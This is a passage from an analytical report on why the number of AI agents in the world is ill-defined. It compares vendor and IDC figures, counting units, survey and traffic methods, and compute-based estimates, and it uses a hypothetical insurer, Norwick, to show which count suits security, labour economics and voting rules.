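To get these results, Norwick would count each instance identifier once, when the instance first starts. Under the earlier naming rules, pausing, moving or rolling back an instance does not add to this count, but forking a copy adds one. Norwick would count a session once, when the claim closes, and record retries as attempts rather than runs. It would also report main agents and sub-agents separately, because a company could otherwise inflate its total by splitting the same work among more sub-agents.

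Automatic counts may depend on the software and on what is counted. According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph reruns every step that followed a checkpoint after restoring it, whereas CrewAI skips the tasks that the checkpoint records as complete. A count of completed steps would therefore grow more in LangGraph for the same rollback. An E2B customer can start many sandboxes from one snapshot, and a count of sandboxes would include all of them, even if the customer wanted only one result.

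### CrewAI's billions of runs

CrewAI makes a popular open-source framework for building groups of agents, which it calls crews. *AgentDID* begins its argument for large-scale identity checks by citing figures from CrewAI's website of more than 60 billion agent runs in total and over 100,000 groups of agents run each day. The researchers took these figures from the site in December 2025. By November 2026, the cited page, which presents CrewAI's open-source software, no longer showed a total.

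CrewAI's other announcements give much smaller numbers and use different terms for what they count. João Moura, the company's chief executive, reported 10,602,922 agent executions in 30 days in a conference talk, *Using agents to build an agent company* (Moura, 2024). The published account of the talk notes that this is not a count of unique agents. In October 2024, the headline of a CrewAI press release announced "10 million+ agents", but its text described 10 million agents executed per month (CrewAI, 2024). Someone who read only the headline would mistake the number of runs per month for the number of agents.

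When CrewAI released version 1.0 of its framework, it reported in a post 1.4 billion "agentic executions" in total and more than 450 million a month. The same post mentions lessons from "tens of millions of runs". CrewAI's *Lessons From 2 Billion Agentic Workflows* reports about 2 billion executions in 12 months.

Some of these figures are compatible if a run means a whole group of agents and an execution means something smaller. At 100,000 groups a day, CrewAI would have run 36.5 million groups in a year, which fits "tens of millions of runs". Two billion executions would then be about 55 per group, perhaps because the company counts each task by each agent as an execution.

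The 60 billion figure is much harder to explain. At 450 million a month, CrewAI would need 11 years to reach it. Even if the company had run 100,000 groups every day for two years, 60 billion agent runs would average more than 800 per group. DocuSign, one of the customers CrewAI describes, uses only five agents to research sales leads and write to them. The 60 billion might be a count of steps or model calls, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many agents need identities.

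The number of agents running at once is also smaller than any of these totals. If each of the 450 million monthly executions lasted one minute, about 10,400 would be running at once on average.

CrewAI could produce a better count than it has published. By default, its software reports to the company each time someone runs a crew. According to CrewAI's documentation, each report includes the number of agents in the crew, whether a workflow is starting or resuming, and whether the program is running in a testing system. CrewAI could use this data to leave out tests and avoid counting resumed work twice. But users can turn the reports off, so the total would still be too low by an unknown amount. CrewAI hasn't explained in its announcements whether its published totals come from this data.

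### Tata Steel's 300 agents and Cognizant's 200

Wu and colleagues say long-running agents are already in use, citing over 300 specialised agents at Tata Steel and more than 200 that serve 350,000 employees at the technology services company Cognizant. The original statements support a narrower claim.

Tata Steel (2026) announced with Google Cloud that it had deployed 300 agents in nine months. Employees, including managers who don't write software, build many of them on an internal platform, so the 300 are probably designs or deployments rather than running instances. The announcement doesn't say how many are still in use. The computing system that runs the agents scales to zero when idle, so there may be no instances running at quiet times, and there could be far more than 300 at busy times. For example, one agent, Safety EyeQ, watches live video from high-risk areas of the plants and could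 need a separate instance for each camera.

Cognizant has used different units when counting the agents behind its staff intranet. On 3 June, Cognizant (2026) described "200-plus specialized agents". Three weeks later, Cognizant's *Q&A* (2026) referred to a 200-agent system, but also to more than 200 "agent capabilities", which include connections to other companies' software. Microsoft counts 80 enterprise agents in its own account of the same intranet. That figure may date from an earlier stage, since Cognizant started with three agents and added the rest over time, or it may leave out some of the capabilities.

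The 350,000 is the number of employees who can use the system. An average of 10,000 do so each day, or about 3%. Cognizant also reports more than 10 million agent interactions in the first five months, which is about 67,000 a day. It describes the response time as seconds. If an interaction lasts ten seconds, then by Little's law

67,000 / 86,400 × 10 ≈ 8

interactions are in progress at an average moment, although each may involve several agents, and the number will be higher during working hours. At its busiest, the system uses up to 60 server pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. A pod isn't an agent either, because one pod can handle requests for many.

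Adding such totals would count some agents more than once. When a Cognizant salesperson asks about pending deals, the intranet passes the question to an agent from Salesforce. Cognizant can count that agent among its 200, Salesforce can count it among the agents its customers use, and the cloud company that hosts it can count it too.

### The forecast of more than a billion agents

The best-known forecast, from the market research company IDC, is 1.3 billion agents by 2028. Microsoft (2025) shows this forecast in a customer presentation and states in a footnote that it sponsored the IDC publication behind it. Allwork.Space's *Microsoft Unveils New Tool To Help Companies Manage The Coming Surge* (2025) reports that Microsoft used the figure again that November to launch Agent 365, a product for keeping track of agents. Microsoft benefits from a large number because it sells such a product,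 which is a reason to look for the method IDC used.

IDC has since published other forecasts:

| IDC forecast | Agents expected | Year | IDC's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, sponsored by Microsoft | 1.3 billion | 2028 | AI agents |
| December 2025 | More than 1 billion | 2029 | Actively deployed agents |
| July 2026 | 79.4 million | 2026 | Active agents |
| July 2026 | 2.216 billion | 2030 | Active agents |

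The newer forecasts are lower. Growth at a steady rate between the July figures for 2026 and 2030 would give about 420 million in 2028, a third of the Microsoft-sponsored forecast for that year. The wording varies even within IDC. In April 2026, *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) repeated the figure of 1 billion for 2029, while an IDC announcement that month (IDC, 2026) put agent deployments in "the billions" by then.

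The forecasts since December come from a model of how fast companies adopt agents. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) explains that the model tracks four types, with separate estimates by region and industry to follow:

- agents inside existing applications, such as a sales system
- standalone agents that work across several applications
- agents that employees configure themselves with little or no programming
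- agents that developers build from scratch for one organisation

In a summary for Chinese readers, IDC adds that agents inside applications are the most widely used type today, and that employee-configured agents will be the most numerous by 2030. The summary doesn't define "active", which is important because an employee can build an agent in an afternoon and never open it again.

IDC's ratios of tasks to agents don't show whether it is counting deployments or instances. It estimates 28.6 million active agents and 44 billion tasks in 2025, or about four tasks a day for each agent. That could describe a deployment with few users, such as one employee's meeting assistant, or an instance that makes four tool calls and ends. For 2029, IDC expects 217 billion actions a day, or roughly 217 for each agent, which could also describe either a deployment or an instance.

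Baidu, the Chinese internet company, has proposed a stricter measure called daily active agents. According to LongPort's *From Token to DAA* (2026), it is meant to count only agents that complete tasks and create value each day, and IDC adopted it for the report that contains the July figures. This would exclude abandoned agents, but somebody has to judge what counts as value. It also doesn't define what counts as one agent, so Norwick could report either 12 or 24,000 daily active agents.

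Some forecasts cover only one country. Yicai's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports* gives IDC's estimate that Chinese enterprises will have more than 350 million agents deployed by 2031. It describes the growth of over 135% a year as faster than in other major markets, although IDC forecasts worldwide growth of 139% a year over a slightly earlier period.

### What registries, surveys and traffic miss

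A registry gives an exact count of its entries, but it misses agents that nobody registered. These may be most agents, since nearly half of organisations in the figures cited earlier ran agents on shared API keys. A registry can also include agents that ended long ago, and it may list one agent under several names. An index of commercial products would miss Norwick's agents, because Norwick built them for its own use and doesn't sell them.

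Surveys can cover companies that keep no registry, but they usually measure how many companies use agents rather than how many agents there are. IDC reports that 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones have agents in production. A company with one agent and a company with ten thousand count equally towards those percentages. If a survey did ask for the number of agents, Norwick's head of security might correctly answer 12 and its head of computing 24,000, because they count different things.

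That disagreement is much larger than the usual sampling error. Several of the company surveys in Perilli's slides have about 1,000 respondents, which gives a margin of error of around three percentage points if the sample is random. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error, but respondents would still disagree about what an agent is.

Survey results can also change as people repeat them. *AgentDID* cites the software company Tray.ai for the finding that 86% of enterprises are expected to deploy agents by 2027. In the web address of the press release it cites, however, the 86% is the share of enterprises that need to upgrade their technology before they can deploy agents.

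Web traffic is easy to collect, but it measures requests rather than agents. Suppose each of Norwick's instances sends ten requests a day to outside services, 240,000 in all. One photo reader stuck in a loop at 2,000 requests a minute would send another 240,000 in two hours, doubling the day's traffic without adding an agent. Traffic can also lead to an undercount. If all of Norwick's agents went through the same proxy, a service that identifies visitors by network address would count them as one visitor. Software downloads are also an unreliable measure. CrewAI reports 1.8 million a month, but an automated testing system may download the same package many times a day, and a developer may use one download to run thousands of agents.

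### Estimating from computing capacity

Another method starts from the computing power available and works out how many agents it could support. Models read and write text in fragments that are also called tokens, though they have nothing to do with access tokens. If one knows how many of these text tokens the world's computers can process each second, then

agents that could run at once = text tokens per second available to agents / text tokens per second used by each

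IDC's forecasts of token use allow a rough calculation of this kind. The table assumes that every running agent uses 50 text tokens a second, about as fast as a model might write.

| Year | IDC's token total | Tokens per second | Agents running at once | IDC's active agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 500 billion a year | 15,900 | About 320 | 28.6 million |
| 2029 | 3.7 trillion a day | 43 million | About 860,000 | More than 1 billion |
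| 2030 | 153 billion billion a year | 4.8 trillion | About 97 billion | 2.2 billion |

The result for 2025 can't be right, because Norwick's 125 running agents would use 6,250 text tokens a second, about 40% of the world's total. IDC's figures also give an average of 11 text tokens per task in 2025, less than a short sentence, and 368,000 in 2030. Between 2029 and 2030, total use would rise more than 100,000-fold.

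The most likely explanation is that IDC mixed units. It labels its 2029 figure "TeraTokens/Calls", so the figure may count calls to a model rather than text tokens, and each call can involve thousands of tokens. If both figures count calls, the 2029 forecast has 17 calls per action and the 2025 estimate has 11 per task, which are both believable. Separately, IDC gives the growth rate as 3,418% a year, but its totals for 2025 and 2030 imply almost 4,900%.

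Even with a reliable token total, the answer would depend on several assumptions:

- **Reading as well as writing.** An agent rereads much of its context at each step. If this raises its use from 50 to 5,000 text tokens a second, the 2030 result falls from 97 billion agents to 970 million.
- **Waiting.** An agent uses no text tokens while it waits for a website or a person. If agents spend four fifths of their time waiting, five times as many can run.
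- **Other uses.** Chatbots and other programs share the same computers. If agents get only half the capacity, the result halves.
- **Spare capacity.** IDC forecasts how much computing agents will use. An estimate of how many *could* run would start from the number of chips and their speed, and would be higher because some chips are always idle.

Reasonable people could choose values for these that differ by a combined factor of a thousand. Capacity estimates still help in judging whether a claim is physically possible and in planning for a sudden increase in agents, since an operator with idle chips can start more within minutes.

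### Which count to use

For a security inventory, Norwick mainly needs a list of its 12 deployments, because it reviews permissions for each deployment. A list of 24,000 instances would be out of date before anyone had read it. During an incident, the security team also needs a list of the instances that are running at that moment and any paused ones that could resume with old permissions.

Labour economists would do better to count work than agents. IDC calls the 2.2 billion agents it expects in 2030 "digital employees", but the number of agents can rise without more work being done. If Norwick gave each main agent ten helpers instead of five, its daily instances would rise from 24,000 to 44,000 even if it settled no more claims. If a person would need two hours to do the work of each session, the 4,000 daily sessions would represent 8,000 hours of work, or a working day for 1,000 people.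 An economist would then subtract the time people spend checking the results, which can be large. CrewAI describes a human resources company whose agent, Andy, drafts answers to more than 3,000 employee requests a month. People reviewed every answer at first, and Andy now handles just over half of its work without review.

Limits on risk should depend on what agents can do at the same time. If only Norwick's main agents can order payments, an average of about 83 instances can do so at any given time. Capping that number would slow the damage from a fault, but a flaw in the model they share could still affect every instance at once. A daily limit on the total paid would work however many agents there were.

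Votes and quotas shouldn't depend on any count that an operator can raise at will. If each instance had a vote in an online forum, Norwick could fork a hundred copies of an agent just before the ballot, and whoever could pay for the most computing would decide the result. Counting deployments instead would encourage companies to split them. A fairer rule would give the vote or quota to the person or organisation responsible and let them divide it among their agents.

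The number of AI agents in the world is undefined until someone specifies the unit, the period and what qualifies as an agent. "How many AI agents are there?" could mean the number of designs on sale or the number of instances started since January, and even perfect records wouldn't show which was meant. A question that specifies all three, such as "How many instances with permission to move money were running at noon yesterday?", has one answer, although nobody can currently collect the data to find it.
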